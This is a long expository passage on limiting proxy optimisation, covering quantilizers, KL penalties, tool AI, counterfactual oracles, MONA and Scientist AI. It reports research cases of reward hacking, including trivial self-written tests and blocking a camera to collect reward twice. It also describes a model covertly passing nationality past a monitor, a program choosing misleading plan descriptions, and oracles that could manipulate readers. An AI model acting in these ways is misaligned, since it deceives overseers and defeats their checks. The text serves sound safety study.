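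In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a system that chooses at random from plans people might plausibly make. It needs a base distribution $\gamma$, which gives the probability that each plan $a$ would come up without optimisation, for instance from ordinary human planners. The quantilizer ranks the plans by proxy score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the probability, and picks among the remaining plans in proportion to their probability under $\gamma$. With $q = 0.01$ it picks from the top 1%. With $q = 1$ it imitates the planners, and as $q$ approaches zero it comes to pick the highest-scoring plan they might ever propose.

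Taylor proved a limit on the harm this can do. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) sets out the main step of the short proof. Let $Q(a)$ be the probability that the quantilizer picks plan $a$.

1. Plans below the cut-off have $Q(a) = 0$.
2. Plans above the cut-off had a combined probability of $q$ and now have a combined probability of 1, so each becomes $1/q$ times as likely. A plan exactly at the cut-off may become less likely than that.
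3. So $Q(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$ for every plan.
4. Let $h(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that plan $a$ would do. Then

$$E_Q[h] = \sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \ \le\ \frac{1}{q} \sum_a \gamma(a)\,h(a) = \frac{E_\gamma[h]}{q}.$$

The expected harm is at most the planners' expected harm divided by $q$. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to describe the harm, or even know what kind it might be.

Suppose one human plan in 10,000 would cause a disaster, and $q = 0.01$. Out of 10,000 typical plans, the quantilizer keeps the 100 with the highest scores. At worst, the disastrous plan is among them, and the quantilizer has a 1 in 100 chance of picking it. A maximiser would pick it every time if the feature that made it disastrous also gave it the highest score.

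A smaller $q$ gives better scores but a weaker limit. If the scores of ordinary plans follow a normal distribution, the trade is:

| $q$ | Average gain in proxy score (standard deviations) | Limit on the risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 10 |

Each row after the first multiplies the permitted risk by ten and adds less to the score than the row before.

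No method scores better than a quantilizer under the same limit. A comment on the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* calls this result the important part of Taylor's work. A method that made some plan more than $1/q$ times as likely as before would exceed the limit if all the harm lay in that plan. To respect the limit wherever the harm lies, a method must therefore keep each plan's probability at or below $\gamma(a)/q$. It scores best by raising the highest-scoring plans to that cap, as a quantilizer does.

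Quantilizing also addresses the objection about building a maximiser. If human planners rarely propose handing everything over to an unlimited optimiser, a quantilizer will rarely propose it either.

### Where the guarantee gives out

The guarantee covers only one choice, but the risk builds up over many. If an aid makes 100 recommendations, each with an independent 1 in 100 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. For human planners whose risk is 1 in 10,000 each time, it would be about 1%.

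The limit on harm is weaker when the harm comes from a combination of choices. Imagine a trading aid that recommends 20 times whether to buy or sell a large block of shares. Human traders are equally likely to do either, and 20 sales in a row would crash the price. The traders would do that about once in a million tries, since $2^{20}$ is a little over a million. Suppose selling scores higher each time. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ always takes the better-scoring half of the options, so it chooses to sell all 20 times. Each sale became only twice as likely, but doubling 20 times turned a one-in-a-million event into a certainty. In general, $n$ separate choices raise the limit from $1/q$ to $1/q^n$ times the original harm.

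Ranking whole sequences of 20 trades and picking one at random from the top half would restore the original limit, so a crash would be at most twice as likely as with human traders. But the aid would then have to choose all 20 trades at the start. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends quantilization to repeated decisions more efficiently by assuming that the harms are independent. The crash breaks that assumption because no single sale causes it.

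The limit also depends on the base distribution. If dispatchers send out a dangerously tired driver one day in 50, dividing by 0.01 gives a limit of 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. A rate as low as 1 in 10,000 is hard to establish, because being 95% confident that the rate is below that would require examining about 30,000 plans and finding no disasters. In practice the designer has only a sample of what people did, and may train a model to imitate it. A model that produced nonsense once in 10,000 plans would look excellent, but if that nonsense scored highly, it could turn up in as many as one recommendation in 100.

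Carey adds the condition that the proxy may overlook harms but not unlimited benefits. Suppose half of all ordinary plans have a benefit of 100 that the proxy misses, and the other half have a harm of 100 that it also misses. These cancel out, so the planners do well enough on average. But if the harmful plans score higher on the proxy, the quantilizer favors them and loses the benefits that offset their harm. Planners with acceptable average results may therefore still be a poor base distribution.

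Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, learning from recordings of human play:

| Task | Proxy | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | distance to the right | stayed on the right-hand hill and did not finish |
| Make a one-legged robot hop forward | forward lean | leaned over and fell |
| Play video pinball without a known trick | game score | trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

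The quantilizers achieved better true results than the maximisers on all three tasks. With $q = 0.01$, they did substantially better than plain imitation of the human players on the hopping robot task, but somewhat worse on the car and pinball tasks. Pinball was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. One difficulty may be the shortage of examples, since the top 1% of Carey's 380 pinball recordings is about four games. The LessWrong page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and these results give little reason to revise that view.

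### Paying for distance

A more common method penalises the system for moving away from the base distribution. Marklund and colleagues write it as

$$\text{maximise } \ \lambda \sum_\pi P(\pi)\,\hat f(\pi) \;-\; \sum_\pi P(\pi) \log \frac{P(\pi)}{P_0(\pi)},$$

where $P(\pi)$ is the probability that the system picks plan $\pi$, $P_0(\pi)$ is its base probability, and $\hat f(\pi)$ is its expected proxy score. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when $P$ and $P_0$ are the same and grows as they separate. The number $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. Developers of language models use a penalty of this kind to keep a model close to an earlier version of itself while they train it on human preferences.

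The best distribution has a simple form:

$$P(\pi) = \frac{P_0(\pi)\, e^{\lambda \hat f(\pi)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the plans, but here the size of the score matters. Take a harmful plan with a base probability of 1 in 10,000, and let $\lambda = 1$. If it scores 5 points more than every other plan, its probability rises to 1.5%. If it scores 10 points more, its probability is 69%. A distance penalty therefore gives weak protection against a gross error such as the one in Dantzig's vinegar entry, unless the designer also limits how high scores can go.

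Marklund and colleagues prove that some limited pressure can be better than none, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They start from the policies that would look best to someone who knew nothing about the particular environment or the designer's wishes, and assume that some of these may in fact be better than others. Then, however strict the limit on how much information the proxy contains about the true objective, there is a proxy within that limit and a pressure $\lambda > 0$ that give a higher true value on average than no pressure. A companion theorem in the same paper covers how much information a proxy must contain to be safe under full pressure.

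The proof looks at what happens when $\lambda$ rises slightly from zero. Plans with above-average proxy scores become more likely, so in any given case the true value $V$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dV}{d\lambda}\Big|_{\lambda = 0} = \text{Cov}_{P_0}(\hat f, f^*),$$

the covariance of proxy score and true value across the base distribution. Marklund and colleagues choose a proxy that consists of a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. The noise cancels out on average, so the average covariance is positive, and a little pressure helps.

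This result is weaker than its name may suggest. It holds for some proxy, not for every proxy. The argument also covers only the first slight increase in pressure, so it does not show how much pressure to apply or when more becomes harmful.

### When the error is close to home

The covariance can also be negative, and then even the first slight pressure does harm. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through a case with five possible outputs and two proxies:

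| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Without any optimisation, the average true reward is 0.3085. Proxy A is badly wrong only about the rare outputs d and e, while Proxy B is badly wrong about output a, which is worthless and the most common.

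Wahi compares several ways of searching. One of them can only tilt the probabilities towards one end of the list or the other, and only by a set amount. Under proxy A, this limit works as the third view predicts. The limited search ends at a true reward of 0.603, while a search with a KL penalty reaches 0.666 and then falls to 0.398 as the pressure rises.

Under proxy B, the same limited search ends with a true reward of 0.042 and a proxy score of 0.870. The probability of output a rises from 50% to 92%, so no output becomes even twice as likely as before. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ would do worse, since it would return a every time and get a true reward of zero. This is consistent with Taylor's theorem, which gives only a weak guarantee when half of the ordinary outputs are already worthless.

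Across the base distribution, proxy A has a correlation of 0.93 with the true reward, and proxy B has one of −0.43. Wahi also gives a general limit on what distance can do. If $g$ is the average proxy score minus the average true reward, $g_0$ is its value before the search, $d$ is the KL divergence and the proxy's errors lie within a range of width $M$, then

$$|g - g_0| \le M\sqrt{d/2}.$$

Under proxy B, the gap was 0.44 before the search began. The search added 0.39, within the formula's maximum increase of 0.44. Limiting distance therefore limits how much the gap grows but does not reduce the gap that was already there.

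The example is an exact calculation that involves no AI model, so it proves that this can happen but not that it often does. A proxy that ranks ordinary outputs so badly should also be easy to catch, since people could score a few dozen outputs and compare their scores with the proxy's. Wahi does cite one real system in which a revised prompt included vocabulary that an automated judge scored more highly. The share of the system's explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at finding defects did not change. The case also illustrates that limiting a prompt's length does not limit distance, since a few words can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

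### Which distance to measure

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the condition that proxy B fails. They assume that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation $r$ across what the base policy ordinarily encounters. If a new policy gains $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ on the proxy and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ on the true reward, each in standard deviations, then

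$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_s \frac{(P(s) - P_0(s))^2}{P_0(s)}.$$

With $r = 0.9$ and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.63 at a distance of $\chi^2 = 1$. If the same proxy gain required a distance of $\chi^2 = 9$, the guaranteed minimum would be −0.34, so the true reward may have fallen.

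The chi-squared distance increases far more than the KL divergence when a rare event becomes common. Raising an event's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 gives a KL divergence of about 3.9 and a chi-squared distance of about 2,500. Laidlaw and colleagues also measure distance between the situations the system gets into (the $s$ in the formula) rather than the actions it takes. If a lorry driver takes one unusual turning, the driver's actions barely change, but the lorry may spend the rest of the day in the wrong town. In four realistic settings, including language model training, their penalty prevented proxy failure better than the usual KL penalty on actions. It still requires a positive correlation to begin with, which somebody has to check using evidence other than the proxy.

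### Stopping when things get worse

Early stopping limits optimisation pressure by ending the search or the training before it finishes. In what Neth calls "chill optimization", people construct the best proxy they can, optimise it, and stop when things start getting worse. Then they look for a better proxy and begin again. They need to know whether the true objective is rising or falling, but they don't have to measure it.

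In Neth's world of happiness and beauty, if the system starts from (3, 3) and people stop it as soon as it begins to reduce beauty, they end with a true value of about 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64.

Neth acknowledges that it is often hard to know whether the true value is rising or falling. A policy's effects may arrive late, and a fall may have a cause other than the policy, such as a natural disaster. The true value may also fall from the start, as it would under Wahi's proxy B, in which case stopping only limits the damage. Public bodies may have legal or institutional reasons to continue anyway.

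Knowing when to stop searching is especially hard for decision aids, because they usually finish before anyone carries out the plan. Nobody was eating the menus while Dantzig's program ran, so their true value could not be observed. To stop the search at the right moment, somebody would have had to judge the menus as the program considered them. Wahi similarly argues that the proxy score may keep rising long after quality has started to fall, so a sensible stopping rule needs separate evidence of quality that the optimiser cannot influence.

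### What the caution costs

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting a system's capabilities also limits the value it can produce, and they regard reducing the risk without this loss as an open problem. The loss comes from the method itself, because a quantilizer never recommends a plan that its base distribution rules out, and the distance penalty for such a plan is infinite. But people often use a decision aid because they want a plan they would not have thought of. Wohlstetter's plan for basing the bombers might have been very rare in a base distribution drawn from the Air Force's own plans.

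How much this matters depends on how good ordinary plans already are. For a family's food budget, the loss is small. A quantilizer working from the menus of thrifty households would never find Stigler's diet, and the diet it chose would cost more, but the family could eat it. But if a laboratory is looking for a drug for a disease that no known drug treats, the best 1% of ordinary proposals may contain nothing that works. There the designers must lower $q$, raise $\lambda$ or widen the base distribution, and each change weakens the protection.

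## Fourth view: let the system advise and people decide

A laboratory with no working drug could also let its program search as hard as it can and have chemists decide what to test. A recommendation has no effect until somebody acts on it, so an absurd one wastes only the time it takes to read. People who hold the fourth view therefore want a person to review each recommendation before anyone acts on it, the role Anne Dantzig had when the machine recommended vinegar.

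A reviewer can reject a bad plan without having said beforehand what might be wrong with it. The forum post *Tools versus agents* describes a hypothetical system that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, one to kill everybody and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A system that acts on its own might carry out the first. If the system only displays its plans, the user can reject the first and keep the second, even though nobody had written a constraint against extinction.

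### Google Maps as the model

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for this view in May 2012, when he criticised the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, for neglecting what he called "tool" AI. The post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. A program that carried out its own choice would be an "agent". Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a set of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation, including the action's likely intermediate results and the other actions that scored well. Since nearly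 all software keeps the calculation separate from what follows it, Karnofsky thought programmers could usually choose the tool version. IBM's Watson gave its own answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its top candidates with their scores.

He granted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. But he saw "no reason to expect intentional trickery", because nothing in the program instructs it to bring about the best-scoring outcome. This distinguished his tool from the "oracle" of earlier discussions, a system that has its own goals but that people confine to answering questions.

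Karnofsky also considered the objection that a system might do harm while gathering data. He would treat the data as fixed and let the tool recommend collecting more. Others had told him that people would build agents anyway to gain power quickly. He replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore a theory of safe goals, so security measures were needed to stop them.

### Plans that nobody can check

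Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied that explaining a plan to the user is a hard problem. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason for the move was a search through billions of positions. A future system might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no chemist could tell by reading the sequence whether the protein would fold as predicted. The chemist could at least make the protein and test it, whereas nobody can test a bomber force in a nuclear war beforehand.

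Programmers could require short explanations, but then the program would also need a score for choosing what to leave out. If explanations score well when users accept good plans, a misleading explanation may score better than an accurate one.

A commenter on Karnofsky's argument pointed to an ambiguity behind this problem. To score a plan, a program predicts its consequences, but it could predict what happens if people carry out the plan or what happens if the program displays it. Suppose the haulage firm has no cap on driving, and its program can describe a ten-hour plan with or without the driving hours:

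| What the program displays | Earnings if carried out | Chance the manager accepts | Expected earnings from displaying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours of driving, fully described | 26 | 90% | 23.4 |
| Ten hours of driving, fully described | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| Ten hours of driving, hours left out | 30 | 90% | 27 |

If the program scores plans by what they would earn when carried out, the ten-hour plan scores highest, but leaving the hours out of the description doesn't raise its score. If a reporting routine always prints the hours, the manager will see them and probably refuse the plan. If the program instead scores what it displays, and that score depends on whether the manager accepts the plan, the misleading description scores highest, even though nobody programmed it to deceive. Karnofsky's tool is therefore safer than an agent only as long as its score doesn't depend on whether people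 accept the plan.

A company can judge an advisory program partly by whether users accept the advice. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* assumes that Google, like most web companies, tests versions of its maps on users and keeps those that increase use. If so, the company selects for effects on people, even if the route-finding code does not.

A summary can also omit the important part even when the system has no incentive to leave it out. Another commenter imagined a program that is asked for peace on earth and reports only that the user should press Enter. Two years later, no people are left. If an objective leaves out salt, the summary probably will too, so the reviewer has to know what to ask about.

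### The pressure to let tools act

Branwen argues that even a safe tool would not remain one for long, because people want results more than advice. For example, someone who asks for directions wants to reach the destination and would prefer not to drive there.

Waiting for people also limits speed more as machines get faster. If a human check takes half the time of each decision on a trading desk, making the rest infinitely fast only doubles the number of decisions. The firm can then gain more speed by removing the person. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Branwen, wins increasingly came from human players' mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

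The essay also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own actions can seek out the most informative data. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, began by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself. A tool trained on records of expert behaviour may learn little about terrible mistakes, since experts rarely make them. This is a good argument for letting systems practise, but AlphaGo practised in a simulated game, and people could still have used it only to suggest moves.

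The economic argument has held up better. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on agents that act and plan across almost any task. Karnofsky had expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI, but his claim that they are safer could still be right. The drawback of using tools varies. A trading firm that waits for a person to decide may lose its business, while a ministry that makes one plan a year loses very little by taking the time to read it.

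### A victory on points

The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that human review might come too late to prevent harm. He was answering people who thought machines must remain under human control because humans make them. Draughts programs could already beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and instruction. People might eventually understand any machine, he wrote, but their criticism of it "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

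One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have switched the factory off at any time, but he didn't know he needed to. Wiener compares this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient has healthy muscles but cannot stand because the brain gets no information about the body's position.

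His most serious example is nuclear war. He thought it likely that learning machines would one day decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. Somebody would have to write the rules for winning these games, and those rules would be a proxy for what the country wants. If the rules don't match what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival.

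Keeping the machine as an adviser would help if generals could study its policy in peacetime. They might notice that the policy wins the war game but leaves their side without any cities. But the generals, like the machine, would have no experience of nuclear war to judge by, and if they tested the policy in another war game with the same rules, it would win again. During an attack, they would have only minutes to decide. Wiener concluded that when we cannot interrupt a machine in time, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really want. This leads back to the first view and the problem of choosing an objective.

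### Forecasts that cannot make themselves true

Some designs deal with manipulation by changing what a system can gain from its answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that a system built to give whichever answer is most likely to come true may, if it has enough freedom of phrasing, choose words that make people fulfil the prediction. Someone who asks about future risks instead wants a warning that stops the predicted event from happening.

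Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from a deliberately pessimistic assumption, which is that the system is arbitrarily intelligent and would use its answers to escape human control if that earned it more reward. Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

1. The system produces its answer $o$ to a question about some future quantity $F$, such as a company's profit.
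2. With a small probability, an "erasure" occurs and nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic process waits for the true value of $F$ and rewards the system for accuracy.
3. Otherwise the system gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The system can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. The reward also has to favour honest forecasts, and the simplest suitable one is $-(F-o)^2$. Given an erasure, its expected value is

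$$-\text{Var}(F \mid \text{erased}) - \big(\mathbb{E}[F \mid \text{erased}] - o\big)^2.$$

The answer affects only the second term, which reaches its best value, zero, when $o$ equals the expected value of $F$ in a world where nobody sees the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a forecast, the company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. Take a company that would make 6 if nobody saw a forecast. The counterfactual oracle learns to answer 6, and if people read that, the company makes

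$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8.$$

An oracle rewarded for accuracy when people read its forecast would answer 10.5, since $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$, and publishing that forecast would make it come true. In the experiment, the counterfactual oracle's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. The design makes published forecasts somewhat less accurate, but it removes the oracle's incentive to influence the outcome.

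It also restricts the questions people can ask. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, somebody must test the treatment whenever an answer is erased, or the reward will have no result to compare the answer with. If an answer is erased, people must not ask another oracle the same question, because the first system might then forecast a world in which they read the second one's answer. The automatic scoring must be impossible to tamper with. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the system's model of the world, so people never lose a real answer.

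The other design in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper limits the system to a short list of answers that people have checked. A system that can only name one of 32 research projects can't make a persuasive speech. People could fund the project it names and another chosen at random, then reward the system according to how much better its choice does. The system must try to maximize only its reward for the current answer, or it might spread a dangerous message over several answers that are each harmless alone. Two systems with 32 possible answers each can together send any of 1,024 messages, so people should check and reward one answer before asking for the next.

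How well a short list works for a decision aid depends on how well people choose what goes on it. If one of the 32 projects is harmful in a way that raises its score, the system will choose it.

### Several plans to choose from

Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, objected that analysts in public planning built models to find "the answer" even though the models left out important parts of the problem. Comparing several objectives did not solve this. Suppose reservoir site A is cheaper and holds more water than site B, but would flood a village. If the model counts only cost and water, A beats B on both, and the analysis discards B, the site the public would prefer. Brill wanted models to produce alternatives and to stimulate people's own ideas.

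The method that grew out of this is modelling to generate alternatives. Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, observed that many plans score nearly the same on what a model counts but differ drastically in what they would do. Some of them may be much better on things the model leaves out. If the aid minimises a cost $f$, and $x^*$ is the cheapest plan, the near-optimal set is

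$$W = \{x \text{ feasible} : f(x) \le (1+\varepsilon)\, f(x^*)\},$$

where the slack $\varepsilon$ is the extra cost that people will consider. The aid then searches $W$ for plans as different as possible from those it has already found.

The haulage firm's best day without a cap, ten hours of driving, earns 30, so with a slack of 10% any day that earns at least 27 counts as near-optimal. Among the near-optimal plans that use the full ten hours, the one most different from the best has seven hours of driving and three at the depot. A manager who sees the two plans side by side may realise that giving up a tenth of the earnings would take a tired driver off the road for three hours. Nobody had to think of tiredness before the search. But the six-hour day the firm really wants earns 26, a little over 13% below the best, so a search with a 10% slack would never show it.

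Energy planners now use the method widely. *G-ORACLE* (2026) cites work by Neumann and Brown, who found that near-optimal renewable power systems for Europe vary greatly in their technology, so policymakers have considerable freedom. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) maps all designs within 10% of the lowest cost for each of several ways of importing energy. In problems like this, any blend of two near-optimal designs is also possible and near-optimal, so analysts can find the extremes and let people choose anything between them.

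People seldom get to decide, but Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, gave 126 residents of Longyearbyen the chance. Longyearbyen is an Arctic settlement that is moving away from coal, and the participants made up about 5% of its population. The researchers computed 56,050 possible energy systems, costing up to 125% more than the cheapest. Residents moved five sliders, for wind, solar power, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen, and saw how each choice affected costs, emissions and the system's vulnerability. The interface allowed only systems that would work.

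The residents mostly chose systems far from the cheapest. The typical investment in wind was close to the cost-optimal amount, but most people added considerable solar power and hydrogen storage, which the cheapest system lacked. Except on the price of heat, people who prioritized a measure generally did better on it than those who did not, so they were not moving the sliders at random.

However, the systems the residents chose cost on average 81% more than the cheapest one, while the extra cost they called acceptable in a questionnaire averaged 26%. Nearly half had named the price of electricity as a priority. Vågerö and colleagues doubt that the residents fully understood the cost or who would pay it. The interface may also have contributed, because it started each person at a random design and its five sliders allowed many more designs far from the cheapest system than close to it. Offering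 alternatives lets people apply values that the model omits, but they may then give too little weight to cost, the one thing the model measured well.

### Approving steps without seeing the results

When an aid advises repeatedly, its developers can also use people's approval to train it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose doing this without letting the system learn from how its plans turn out. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours an action according to its immediate reward plus all the later rewards it leads to. In MONA, training favours the action that maximises

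$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The system can learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer checked that the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole task. Suppose easy tests and thorough tests both earn 1 for correctness, and the code then earns 1 on the easy tests but 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training favours easy tests because it uses the total reward, which is 2 for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the reward for correctness, which is 1 in both cases, so it does not favour easy tests even though the overseer never noticed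 the problem.

With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, scored well on them, and did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate set. The researchers had told the model at the start to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve, and they think this may have affected what it learned.

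In another experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training scored higher than was possible without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model did much worse. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and the change had no effect on it.

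The researchers accidentally reversed the penalty in one case, which rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinarily trained model still passed the information on covertly. They think language models may already tend to avoid mentioning nationality. The result is therefore weak evidence that monitoring teaches models to hide information, but it shows that a model can learn to pass hidden information between its steps.

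The last experiment used a simple grid world where a system earns 1 for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the game when it detects a block going in. The system can use one block to obstruct the camera, then push both blocks in and collect the reward twice. Systems trained to look far enough ahead learned to do this, while the MONA system pushed in one block, as intended.

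These gains depend on overseers who judge a step without using its results. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a second, unchanging model make a loan decision from each summary, and based approval of the summary on that decision's score. Summaries that hid the nationality led to better scores, so the system again learned to hide it. MONA also doesn't prevent bad actions that need only one step, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers. If overseers are wrong about what works, the system will learn their mistakes, because their approval doesn't take into account the results that could correct them.

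### A system that predicts but does not plan

Bengio and colleagues would go further and remove goals from the system. The "Scientist AI" in their 2025 paper has one part that produces theories to explain its data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. It outputs the probability that a statement is true, given a context. A hospital could ask how likely a staffing plan is to leave a ward without a nurse, but the system would not choose a plan or try to get one accepted.

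Predicting text is not enough for this, because people write to persuade, and a system that imitates them may pick up their aims. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose recording most training text as facts about who said what. Given "Author A wrote X", the system would have to estimate separately whether X is true. Training would use only a fixed dataset and would never reward a prediction for what happened after people read it.

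The 2026 paper also proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The paper groups randomly initialised predictors by how well they do on the training objective, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply such a share. As a hypothetical example, if at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous in every group, and training could make dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small, because doing serious harm would take many coordinated errors that nothing in training rewards. The strength of the guarantee depends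 on that argument.

The proof covers harm from hidden goals inside the predictor, but not misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, or harm from a larger system that uses the predictor to act. The paper also sets out requirements for converting text into records of who said what, but gives no finished method. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and then doing it. Bengio and colleagues suggest using another copy of the predictor as a guardrail to block any answer whose estimated risk of harm is too high.

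A simpler difficulty with a decision aid is that somebody still has to find the plans. A search for them has a goal even if the predictor has none, and it can exploit the predictor's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000. That is good protection for a person who asks about a single plan. But if a program searches through 10,000 harmful plans that all score higher than any safe one, about ten will pass, and the program will recommend the highest-scoring of those.

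### What people can recognise

Approval limits the system to plans that people can recognise as good. AlphaGo's Move 37, in its 2016 match against the grandmaster Lee Sedol, looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained with MONA would find it difficult, if not impossible, to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. AlphaGo could safely learn it because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the objective is a proxy, a baffling plan may be brilliant or may score well only because of an error in the proxy, and the reviewer often can't tell which.

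The limit still leaves room for many plans that people can recognise as good but would never have thought of. Air Force officers, for example, could follow Wohlstetter's reasons for his bomber-basing plan once he explained them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a reviewer could also get help by commissioning a research team or opening a prediction market, where people bet on how well a step will turn out. But traders might notice that the applicant's nationality is hidden in a loan summary, correctly predict that the summary will score highly, and bet in its favour. The overseer would then approve it without learning of the trick.

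## Does optimising harder make a proxy worse?

If a loan program learned to hide nationality in its summaries, the developers could correct its score or make it search less thoroughly for a high score. People who hold the first view think correcting the score is enough, while people who hold the third view expect a thorough search to keep finding new faults. Mathematics and experiments can partly settle this disagreement, which depends on whether a more thorough search for a high proxy score leads to worse results on the true objective. If it does, each improvement in the search makes the proxy's remaining errors more harmful. Otherwise, designers can revise the proxy whenever they notice a problem.

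### When the damage has no limit

A finished search leaves every uncounted feature at its lower bound, which may or may not matter much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for the condition under which it always ends badly. With $U$ for the true objective and $C$ for the cost function, they consider the set of states

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\}$$

and require it to be compact for every number $u$. Here a compact set is one that includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. So however low a standard $u$ people set, going far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or worse than $u$. The set ignores the features' lower bounds, which come in separately.

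They prove that this condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy can push the true value below any level one cares to name, provided an uncounted feature has a low enough lower bound. The main direction of the proof is short:

1. Pick a level $u$. Among the possible states worth at least $u$, compactness guarantees that one has the highest proxy score.
2. From that state, lower an uncounted feature a little and spend the savings on a counted one. The proxy score rises.
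3. The new state must be worth less than $u$, because the old one had the highest proxy score of all the states worth at least $u$. The same goes for every state with a still higher score.
4. A search that continues to the maximum therefore ends among states worth less than $u$.

Neth's world of happiness and beauty, with its limit $2^x + 2^y \le 20$ and true value $x + y$, meets the condition. Suppose beauty $y$ can fall below zero, so that negative numbers stand for ugliness, and the proxy counts only happiness:

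| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness at the proxy optimum | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
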